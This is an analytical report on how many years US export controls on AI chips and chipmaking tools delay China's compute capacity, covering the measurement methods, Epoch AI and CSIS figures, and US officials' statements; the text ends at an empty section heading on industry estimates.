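# Estimates of how many years export controls delay China's AI compute capacity

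## What the controls restrict and what "years behind" can mean

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has since tightened the rules several times. Chips suit export controls because they are physical goods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, whereas a few firms dominate the key steps in making AI chips.

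Officials, think tanks and chip executives have often given a single number for how many years China is behind, and their figures range from eighteen months to decades. Many of these figures do not contradict each other, because some refer to lithography machines, some to chips, and others to all the computing power ("compute") in a country's data centres. "Behind" can also refer to the gap that exists today, the time China would need to close it, or the part of it that the controls caused.

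### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its AI chips and pays TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, to produce them. A foundry is a factory that manufactures other firms' designs. Huawei, China's leading designer, depends mainly on SMIC, China's most advanced foundry. Both Nvidia and Huawei need specialised software that simulates a circuit and translates it into manufacturing instructions.

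The foundry then builds the circuit on a silicon wafer. In lithography, a machine uses light to print the circuit's pattern. Finer patterns fit more transistors into each square millimetre, so the same area of silicon can do more computing. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), and a smaller number means denser transistors. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

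A foundry without EUV can still print dense patterns by multipatterning, which splits each pattern into several simpler ones and exposes the wafer once for each. SMIC has made 7 nm chips this way, including AI chips for Huawei, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Every extra exposure slows production, raises the cost and adds a chance of error.

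Each wafer is cut into individual pieces of silicon called dies. A logic die, the kind used for computing, can measure at most about 850 square millimetres. Large dies are more likely than small ones to contain a defect, so a foundry with an immature process throws away a large share of its biggest dies.

The chip also needs memory, which comes from different companies. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking memory dies and running connections vertically through the stack. Without fast memory, the processor sits idle waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. The analyst Dylan Patel, whom CSIS cites, estimates that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

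A packaging plant places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose dense wiring connects them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks in one package. A shortage at any of these stages delays the finished product or changes its design. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, infers that Huawei designed one of its 2026 chips around slower memory because it could not get enough HBM.

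### Which step each control touches

The first major restriction was on lithography and came from the Netherlands. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. US officials wanted to stop the sale but found no legal way to do so. They could require a licence for a foreign product only if American components made up more than 25% of its value, and an audit found that ASML's machine fell below that threshold. They turned to persuasion instead, as described in Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The Secretary of State lobbied the Dutch prime minister, who later received an American intelligence report at the White House. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML denied that it had held back the order under US pressure, telling the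 South China Morning Post that its renewal request was still pending. No EUV machine has ever gone to a customer in China.

In 2020 the United States closed a second route to advanced manufacturing by barring TSMC from making chips that Huawei designed. It used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American equipment. TSMC could not run its factories without such equipment, so it had to comply.

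The rules of 7 October 2022 were much broader, covering both finished chips and manufacturing. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, BIS banned the export to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. BIS also restricted the tools that Chinese factories could buy, and Berkeley Lab's outline of the rule lists limits on the activities of "US persons" too. Equipment useful only for advanced chips needed a licence for any buyer in China, while equipment that also serves older processes needed one only if the buyer was making advanced chips. This second rule depends on the seller knowing what the buyer makes, and industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others kept buying through shell companies.

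Nvidia adapted to the 2022 limits by selling modified chips, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS banned those too and extended the chip restrictions to companies headquartered in China, wherever they bought the chips. The same package extended the equipment controls from EUV to the better DUV machines. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) reported limits on some of its DUV systems for a small number of advanced Chinese plants, and the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two models. Older DUV machines stayed on sale. China still provided roughly 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

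Chinese firms could import high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in very large quantities for two more years, and Huawei bought most of its supply from Samsung and its competitors. On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted exports of HBM to the whole of China, using the foreign direct product rule to reach the Korean producers. The limit is a bandwidth of 3.3 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory stack. In practice this permits HBM2, a 2016 technology, for buyers who will not use it for AI, and blocks everything newer. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) also listed 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. Some of that equipment is used to make HBM, so the package made it harder for China to produce the memory it could no longer buy. Other items were listed to make multipatterning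 harder.

These controls can take a year or more to affect how many chips China makes. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the limits on HBM took effect, and Huawei was still building chips from that stock in 2026.

### Five things an estimate may measure

| Object of measurement | What it compares | Controls up to 2024 that act on it directly |
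|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | How densely a country's foundries can print transistors in volume | EUV block, limits on tools |
| Single chip | The performance of the best AI chip a country's firms produce | EUV block, limits on tools, ban on foreign foundries, HBM limits |
| Yearly compute production | The combined computing power of all the AI chips made in a year | As for the single chip, with more weight on HBM |
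| Available compute | All the computing power that a country's firms can use, whatever its origin | All of the above, plus the ban on chip sales |
| AI models | How well the best models perform, and when they appeared | None; effects run through available compute |

A country's position on one row of this table is a weak predictor of its position on the next. A designer whose foundry is limited to an old process can still improve its chips by using larger dies or putting more of them in each package. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get most of its gains over the next few years this way. Huawei also links hundreds of weaker chips into a single system, which chip-to-chip comparisons don't capture.

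Yearly production depends on how many chips a country makes as well as how well each one performs. Analysts multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's performance and usually express the total in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A country with a respectable chip can score very badly on this measure if it makes few of them.

A country's available compute is a stock built up over years from several sources, so yearly domestic production accounts for only part of it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 China would have about 2.7 million foreign-designed AI chips, modified for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million domestic ones. Counting only the domestic chips would leave out more than half of that total. The projection also excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres.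 BIS (2026) moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026.

Model quality depends less directly on chip manufacturing, because it also depends on algorithms, data and how a country distributes its compute. CSIS argues that China's total compute matters less than whether it can concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to match its American rivals. If that is right, China can have much less compute than the United States and still have a best model that is only slightly behind, at least as long as one well-supplied Chinese lab can carry out the largest training runs.

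Two of these measures differed widely in 2025. Early that year, a team in Shenzhen completed China's first working prototype of an EUV machine, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML built its first prototype in 2001, so by that comparison China was 24 years behind in the most important chipmaking tool. But Epoch AI, which scores models on a capabilities index, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and by 14 months at most. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Mozilla estimated the lag at four months for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

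These numbers are consistent because a Chinese laboratory needs chips but not a Chinese EUV machine, and for years it could buy Nvidia's chips. People who say "decades" and people who say "months" may both be correct, yet give opposite impressions of how well the controls are working.

### Lag, catch-up time and delay

Even when it is clear what an estimate measures, it can be unclear what its years count. Let U(t) be the level the United States has reached in year t on the chosen measure, and C(t) China's level in the same year.

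*Lag* is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. It is the number L for which U(t − L) = C(t). If a Chinese company launches a chip in 2026 that matches an American chip of 2022, the lag is four years. Analysts can measure a lag from the historical record, provided they compare the same stage in both countries, such as prototypes or mass production.

*Catch-up time* is the number of years from now that the follower needs to draw level with the leader, or the K for which C(t + K) = U(t + K). It depends on how fast both sides move, so the same lag can go with different catch-up times. Suppose the leader climbs one step a year and the follower is four steps below, a lag of four years. If the follower also climbs one step a year, the lag stays at four years and it never catches up. If it climbs two steps a year, it catches up in four years; at one and a half steps a year,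 it needs eight.

People sometimes use "catching up" to mean reaching the point where the leader is today, or was at some earlier date, which is easier than drawing level. ASML, for example, needed 18 years to get from its EUV prototype to the first commercially available chips in 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips from its own prototype by 2028, and people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic. Even 2030 would be only 11 years after ASML's milestone, so a 24-year lag at the prototype stage need not mean a 24-year wait. China would still be behind ASML in 2030, because making working chips on a prototype falls short of commercial production and ASML's technology will have advanced by then.

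*Delay* is how much later China reaches a given level because of the controls. If C(t) is China's actual path and C₀(t) is the path it would have followed without the controls, the delay is the number D for which C(t) = C₀(t − D). In December 2024, BIS gave "slowing" China's development of advanced AI as one of its two main objectives, and delay would show whether BIS has succeeded. Delay is also the hardest of the three to estimate, because nobody can observe C₀.

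An invented case shows why a lag cannot stand in for it. Take again the Chinese chip of 2026 that matches an American chip of 2022:

- Without controls, the company would also have launched it in 2026, because its engineers needed that long anyway. The lag is four years and the delay is zero.
- Without controls, it would have launched the chip in 2024. The controls caused two of the four years, and China would have been two years behind regardless.
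- Without controls, it would have launched the chip in 2022, level with the Americans. The controls caused the entire lag.

The 2026 chip is identical in each case, and so is the lag that an analyst would report.

The estimated delay also depends on which controls the analyst imagines removing. Removing only the rules from October 2022 onwards would still leave China without EUV machines and Huawei without access to TSMC, because those restrictions date from 2019 and 2020. Removing all controls from 2019 onwards would allow both, and would probably make the estimated delay much longer.

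The same export control can delay China on one measure while speeding it up on another. The ban on Nvidia's best chips leaves Chinese firms with less compute than they would otherwise have bought. But it also pushes Chinese laboratories onto Huawei's hardware, and Epoch AI thinks feedback from these demanding customers could help Huawei improve its software faster. The import ban alone might therefore bring forward some progress in the quality of domestic chips, while the limits on tools and memory hold it back.

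## How a gap in computing power is converted into years

Analysts usually measure a compute gap as a ratio first. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The equivalent gap in years depends on how fast Nvidia's output grows. If it triples every year, it grows 25-fold in about three years, but if it grows by half each year, the same increase takes almost eight.

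### Counting in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, converts each chip into H100 equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. In 8-bit arithmetic, each number is stored in eight binary digits, which makes calculations less precise but faster, and the major AI labs now use such formats widely. The database counts only "dense" operations, so it leaves out the doubling in speed that Nvidia's chips can in theory reach when the data contains enough zeros to skip.

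The H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. Huawei's older 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. Adding up the chips this way gives Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 0.88 million H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

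### Date matching

The more direct method is to find when the leader reached the follower's current level. Epoch AI does this for chips. Huawei's 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed and comparable memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor). The H100 began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips four years behind. This method requires a record of the leader's past performance but no assumption about growth.

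Chips are hard to match because their performance improves in jumps. Nvidia's flagship before the H100 was the A100 of 2020, which counts as roughly a third of an H100. The 950DT's arithmetic speed falls between the two, so it lags by at least four years on that measure.

The choice of date can matter even more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best Nvidia chip that US rules let China buy with the B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025. Once Washington agreed to exports of the H200, the gap was 3.54-fold, and the paper dates it to 2024, when Nvidia surpassed the H200's speed. But the H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes, so Nvidia had first reached that speed in 2022 with the H100. The lag in 2025 was therefore one year or three, depending on the date used. Both dates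 satisfy U(t − L) = C(t), because Nvidia's best chip stayed at that level for two years. Date matching usually takes the date when the leader first reached the level, which gives a lag of three years.

### The ratio formula

An analyst without a good record of the leader's past can still estimate the lag from a growth rate. Let R be the leader's advantage, U(t) / C(t), and let g be the factor by which the leader grows each year. By the definition of lag, the leader stood at C(t) exactly L years ago, and it has grown by g every year since:

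U(t) = C(t) × gᴸ

R = U(t) / C(t) = gᴸ, so L = ln R / ln g

Epoch AI gives a lag in years for Huawei's chips but not for Huawei's total output. The years below are this report's calculations from Epoch AI's output figures.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Output would grow about 4.3-fold in two years, so the annual growth factor g is the square root of 4.3, or about 2.1. At that rate, a 25-fold gap equals ln 25 / ln g, or about 4.4 years. The same gap is 7.9 years if g is 1.5 and 2.9 years if g is 3.

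The lag is much less sensitive to R than to g. Doubling any gap adds ln 2 / ln g to the lag, which is about 0.9 years here, whether the gap goes from 2 to 4 or from 25 to 50. Most of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for chip sales extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, and an error of that size in R would change the lag by roughly half a year. An accurate growth rate is therefore usually more important to the estimate than an accurate chip count.

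### Checking the formula against Nvidia's record

Nvidia's past sales provide a direct check on the 4.4-year lag. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026 add up to 0.27 million H100-equivalents in 2022, 1.1 million in 2023 and 3.3 million in 2024. At that rate of growth, Nvidia's sales over the previous twelve months passed Huawei's 2026 total of 0.88 million in about November 2023. That is 3.1 years before the end of 2026, a lag well short of 4.4 years.

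The two answers differ because the formula should use the leader's growth during the lag, but the 2.1-fold growth rate is a forecast for the years after 2026. From 2023 to 2026, Nvidia's output grew about 2.8-fold a year. With that value, the formula also gives 3.1 years, which is the better estimate of the lag. The 4.4 years is instead how long Huawei would need to reach Nvidia's 2026 output if Huawei grew as fast as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to grow.

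Errors in the sales record matter little by comparison. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing revenue by typical prices. Its count for the Blackwell generation was about 15% lower than Nvidia's own. An error of that size shifts the lag by less than three months.

Growth rates vary a lot with the period and what the analyst counts. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Its January 2026 data showed the computing power of chips sold each quarter by all major designers growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A newer Epoch AI estimate is 2.5-fold since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023.

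| Yearly growth factor | What grew at that rate | Lag for a 25-fold gap (years) | Added by each doubling of the gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Illustration | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 2.1 | Nvidia's yearly output, 2026–2028 (forecast) | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 2.3 | Nvidia's installed compute since 2019 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | Quarterly sales, all major designers, since 2024 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.8 | Nvidia's yearly output, 2023–2026 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
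| 3.0 | Illustration | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 3.3 | Quarterly sales, all major designers, since 2022 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

Every row except the two illustrations uses a defensible growth rate, yet the estimated lags still range from 2.7 to 4.4 years. Nvidia's growth has slowed since 2023. If it settles at a lower rate, a constant 25-fold gap will convert to a longer and longer lag, even though Huawei is growing just as fast.

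Date matching and the formula agree where growth has been steady. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry listed a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the world's largest. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site passed 80,000 in August 2024 and has since doubled every seven months. Both methods put the Huawei site 2.2 years behind the record.

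### Growth rates for single chips

To convert a performance gap between chips into years, analysts need the rate at which individual chips improve. The total computing power Nvidia sells grows much faster than that, because the company sells more chips each year as well as better ones. The most detailed measurements of chip improvement come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each specification. For the fastest chip of each year, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew by 68.7% a year, doubling every 1.32 years, while memory bandwidth grew by 29.6% a year, doubling every 2.68 years. Across all 102 chips, arithmetic speed grew by 62.3% a year and memory bandwidth by 22.6%.

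Because these rates differ, a ratio can mislead on its own. At the even coarser 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 series on paper, but it has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. At the growth rates for Nvidia's fastest chips, the gap in arithmetic converts to 3.7 years and the gap in bandwidth to 2.7. Applying the arithmetic growth rate to bandwidth would give 1.3 years, about half the right answer.

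Both figures are counted back from mid-2025, when the B300 first shipped. Huawei planned the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, so its lag at launch is more than a year longer than either figure.

The estimated delay also depends on the numerical precision at which the chips are compared. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so the ratio between two chips usually stays the same. But the B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Comparing the chips at 8 bits instead of 4 therefore reduces its lead over the 950DT from 6.75-fold to 4.5-fold, and the estimated delay from 3.7 years to 2.9.

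Even the measured growth rate is disputed. An earlier Epoch AI study found that 16-bit speed improved by 36% a year, which would raise the lag implied by the 6.75-fold gap to 6.2 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to Epoch AI's broader sample, which included many rarely used processors, and to its separate analysis of Nvidia's specialised AI circuits and the older general-purpose ones. Their narrower sample is better suited to measuring the gap between Huawei and Nvidia because it follows only the leader.

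### Paper speed and real work

H100-equivalents measure chips' peak performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit and cautions about its limits. The largest distortion probably comes from software. Epoch AI describes the tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. If Huawei's customers got half as much useful computing from each unit of peak performance as Nvidia's do, the real gap in 2026 would be 50-fold, and at an annual growth factor of 2.1 the lag would be 0.9 years longer.

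The estimated lag is shorter when measured by memory bandwidth instead of computing speed. Epoch AI modelled a 2028 scenario in which Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM. Nvidia's output would have about 100 times the total computing speed of Huawei's but only 32 times the total bandwidth. At the same growth factor, using bandwidth shortens the lag by about a year and a half. Bandwidth is the better measure for some work, such as generating a chatbot's answers, because the chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly.

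A measure closer to real use can also change g. In a November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A 25-fold gap equals 2.1 years of growth at the first rate and 3.4 at the second, but the gap between Huawei and Nvidia would also have to be remeasured in terms of agent capacity.

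### Yearly output and accumulated stock

The output figures so far cover one year's production rather than the accumulated stock of chips, but Huawei's lag behind Nvidia is similar by either measure. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei from 2024 to 2026 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a total that Nvidia's sales since 2022 passed in early 2024. The lag is therefore 2.9 years by accumulated stock, compared with 3.1 years by yearly output, though the Huawei and Nvidia totals both leave out earlier chips.

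Counting a country's chips instead of a company's changes the estimated lag more. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 large systems, puts the shares at 75% and 15%. If the American stock grew 2.3-fold a year, like Nvidia's installed compute, these gaps of about sevenfold and fivefold equal lags of 2.4 and 1.9 years. Much of the difference from Huawei's lag arises because China's stock includes Nvidia chips and Huawei's output does not.

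Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes three months. Comparing one country's sales with another's working chips would shift the estimated lag by about 0.3 years.

### Why a lag is not a waiting time

Catch-up time depends on the follower's growth as well as the leader's. If the follower grows by a factor h each year and the leader by g, they draw level after K years, when C × hᴷ = U × gᴷ. Solving for K gives:

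K = ln R / (ln h − ln g)

Catch-up time equals the lag only when Huawei's annual growth factor is the square of Nvidia's. If Nvidia grows 2.1-fold a year, Huawei would have to grow about 4.3-fold every year to close a 25-fold gap in 4.4 years. If Huawei tripled its output each year, it would need almost nine years.

By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's output grows only about 1.7-fold from 2025 to 2026. At that rate, Huawei would take more than six years to reach Nvidia's 2026 output. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.1-fold a year, Huawei would never catch up, and its lag would grow by about 0.3 years each year (1 − ln h / ln g, where h and g are the annual growth factors of Huawei and Nvidia).

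## What US officials said from 2022 to 2024

Three weeks before BIS issued its October 2022 rules, the White House announced a new aim for export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) told a technology summit that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

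The old aim of a two-generation lead amounts to roughly four years at the pace of Nvidia's releases of the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. A sliding scale keeps the lag constant because the regulator lets the follower buy chips one generation newer each time the leader advances a generation. The new aim sets no numerical target and no upper limit on the lead.

At a think-tank event on 27 October, transcribed in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), a questioner asked Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, whether the limit on chip exports would rise as technology advanced or stay where it was. Estevez replied that BIS had set a floor and expected to keep it there. If a fixed limit holds while the leader keeps improving, the follower's lag grows by a year every year.

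### Where officials meant to hold China

The limits on manufacturing were also fixed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the press release of 7 October 2022, lists three thresholds:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, if they use transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat;
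- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between neighbouring lines) of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS would normally refuse a licence to equip a Chinese-owned factory in China that made such chips, and would decide case by case if the owner was a multinational. Estevez said China could still make chips at 28 nm and above, for products such as washing machines.

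SMIC had offered 14 nm chips since 2019, so the threshold for logic chips was set below its existing capability. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* concludes that the US government wanted to push Chinese chipmaking backwards. Without American spare parts, software updates, maintenance and advice, Chinese firms would have to close their advanced production lines or convert them to older processes. TSMC had been mass-producing 7 nm chips since 2018 at the latest, so if the controls had succeeded, they would have immediately put Chinese foundries more than four years behind TSMC.

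### No official figure for the delay

One of the first public comments on the rules came from Jim Lewis, a technology expert at CSIS, not an official. Axios' *Biden administration imposes limits on semiconductor exports to China* (2022) quotes him as saying, "This will set the Chinese back years."

The main government documents of autumn 2022, including Sullivan's speech, the press release and the rule itself, contain no estimate of the delay. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), does forecast 1,700 more licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them for the newly restricted chips. On a public call a week later, Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, repeated the aim of having the largest possible lead, according to AJOT's *Biden's chip export controls designed to give US an advantage, official says*.

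Estevez came closest to estimating the delay. When an audience member asked whether the government had assessed the risk that the rules would push China to build its own industry faster, he said that he would not discount Chinese ingenuity, but that "we've slowed them down enough". He did not say how much the rules had slowed China or what would count as enough. He also described the aim more modestly than Sullivan had, as "just trying to keep ahead", which even a very small lead would satisfy.

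BIS did not have to publish an estimate because it classed the rule as a military and foreign affairs matter, which exempted the rule from the cost-benefit assessment that major regulations normally need. A classified estimate may exist, since Estevez mentioned a team of BIS analysts with high security clearances. Publishing one would have been awkward, though, because Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary and Estevez's superior, said during a visit to China in August 2023 that the United States did not seek "to hold China's economy back", as Fortune (2023) reported.

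### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023, during that visit, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro smartphone. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon had designed the main processor, and SMIC had made it at 7 nm without EUV machines. Earlier controls had almost driven Huawei out of the 5G phone market. The company sold 240 million phones in 2019 and, at the start of 2023, hoped to sell 30 million that year.

Chinese state media said that American "extreme suppression" had failed. Sullivan declined to comment until the government knew more about the chip. A group of Republicans in Congress wrote that they were "extremely troubled and perplexed".

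US officials had less reason for surprise than their reactions suggest. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, three months before the new rules. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory, but SMIC had been working on the more advanced version of its process since at least early 2020.

SMIC also had most of the equipment it needed. CSIS's industry sources said chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their tools when they move between these nodes. When the Commerce Department restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to licences for items "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below, which in practice blocked little except EUV. Between November 2020 and April 2021, it approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. After October 2022, SMIC could still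 buy equipment from Japan until July 2023 and from the Netherlands until September 2023. Dutch firms then had until the end of that year to deliver orders already licensed.

In December 2023, Raimondo told a defence forum that the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China" and would not let it catch up, according to Breaking Defense's *'Game on'* (2023). She called AI chips and supercomputing in the wrong hands "as deadly as any weapon" and asked Congress for more money for enforcement. Her "couple of years" is a lag, and she applied it to supercomputing, AI technology and AI chips together. Taken literally, it is about half the two-generation lead that Sullivan had called inadequate 15 months earlier.

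By April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's tone had changed. Asked about Huawei's phone on CBS's *60 Minutes*, she said that "the export controls are working because that chip is not nearly as good" (Kontan, *US Commerce Secretary Downplays Chip in Advanced Huawei Phone*). *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'* (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024) reported that she presented the technology gap as a success for the Biden administration. But three days later, two members of Congress called in a letter for depriving Huawei of American technology to slow China's advance (Rubio and Stefanik, 2024).

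### Failure or success

Critics of the controls and Raimondo both had the facts about Huawei's 7 nm chip right, but the critics measured it against the 14 nm threshold, while Raimondo measured it against the best chip on the market. Bloomberg Law's *Raimondo Says Huawei's Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech* (2024) notes that 7 nm was generations ahead of where Washington had hoped to stop China. TechSpot compares the chip with the 3 nm processor in Apple's iPhone 15 Pro, which was generations ahead.

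Calling the phone proof of failure assumes that the controls were meant to hold China at the threshold and had been in place long enough to do so. The text of the rule supports the first assumption. The second is weak, because SMIC had bought much of its equipment and done much of its development before October 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese limits had barely begun. The phone is better evidence that the earlier restrictions had many gaps. CSIS also warns that a policy can miss some of its goals and still be useful.

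Raimondo's reading depends on a different assumption, that China would have been closer to the frontier without the controls. China could be "years behind" even if the controls had not delayed it, so the lag alone doesn't show that they are "working." Part of SMIC's lag predates the rules she was defending, since SMIC was only starting to sell 14 nm chips in 2019, when TSMC had already reached 7 nm.

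Huawei's history gives her a better argument. In late 2018, Apple and Huawei were the only companies selling phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both. Five years later, Apple was at 3 nm and Huawei was back at 7 nm. In CSIS's view, Huawei's designers had not fallen behind, so most of that gap probably comes from losing access to TSMC. But the Trump administration cut off that access in 2020, so the phone is some evidence that export controls can cause a long delay, and very little evidence about the October 2022 controls.

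Each side could also have reached the same conclusion about a quite different chip, since a 5 nm processor would still have trailed Apple's and a 10 nm one would still have crossed the threshold. If officials had said in 2022 when they expected a Chinese 7 nm phone, the Mate 60 Pro would have been a real test of their policy.

### From phone chips to AI chips

A foundry that can make a good phone processor may still be unable to make many AI chips, mainly because AI chips are larger. CSIS assumes that about 550 of Huawei's phone processors fit on one wafer. A die near the maximum size uses roughly six times as much silicon, so at most about 90 fit on the same wafer.

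Larger dies also fail more often. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work, at roughly 50% in 2023. TSMC had reached 76% early in its own 7 nm production. Suppose that defects fall at random and that a phone-sized piece of silicon has a 50% chance of containing none. A die six times as large works only if all six pieces are clean:

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%

Real yields are better than this because defects tend to cluster and manufacturers can disable the faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest. Large chips are still at a disadvantage, which is why AI chip designers usually adopt a new process about two years after phone makers do.

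CSIS nevertheless thought in 2023 that SMIC might be able to make 10 million AI chips a year, even at low yields. That figure is based on SMIC reaching its planned 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and using none of them for phones. That is 24 good chips per wafer, a yield of about a quarter. Cost would not necessarily have stopped SMIC, because at $10,000 a wafer the Chinese government could have paid for the whole output with $4.2 billion a year.

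Production seems to have fallen well short of that. Gregory Allen of CSIS, interviewing Estevez in January 2025, said that SMIC was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month and that only 20% of the AI chips worked as of November 2024 (CSIS, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*). His source was someone in contact with Huawei's suppliers, so the figures are second-hand. Allen blamed a shortage of American machines that deposit and etch thin layers on the wafer.

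Phone processors and AI chips also use the same supply of wafers. Industry analysts expected Huawei to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with SMIC's processors. At a 50% yield, that many phones would need about 18,000 wafers a month, nearly all of the capacity Allen described. SMIC's yield on phone processors had probably improved by then, which would have left more wafers for AI chips. Still, strong sales of the Mate 60 Pro and its successors may have reduced AI chip production, at least until SMIC could add capacity.

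A phone doesn't need HBM or the packaging that joins HBM to an AI processor, so the Mate 60 Pro provided no evidence about whether China could supply either.

### "Speed bumps"

Raimondo changed her emphasis again as she prepared to leave office. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told the Wall Street Journal in December 2024. She also said that the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories and research in the United States, "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*). Three weeks earlier, her department had announced new controls with the stated aim of slowing China down.

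In the same interview she called the controls "speed bumps". Van Gerven (2025), in *US Commerce Secretary*, took this to mean they were largely ineffective. But a speed bump slows drivers, so the phrase fits a short delay better than no delay.

Estevez defended the milder interpretation in his January 2025 interview. He said Raimondo had meant that the United States must invest in its own chipmaking, not that BIS's work was worthless. He called export controls "a hurdle, a bump in the path" and said they would never bring China to "a dead stop". That expectation was much more modest than the 2022 plan, which was to force Chinese foundries back to processes less advanced than 14 nm and keep them there.

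Estevez rejected the criticism that the controls had made China more determined to replace American technology. The intelligence he had read indicated that China was already on that path, and he thought nothing BIS did was speeding it up. When Allen asked him to grade his own work, Estevez said "I think we're doing well", but still gave no estimate of how much time the controls had cost China.

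## Chip industry estimates of five years, ten years and decades

Estevez never estimated the delay in years, but people in the chip industry have said China is anywhere from about five years to decades behind. The five-year figure is the easiest to check because it comes from comparing the dates when foundries began selling the same generation of chip.

### Five years in volume production

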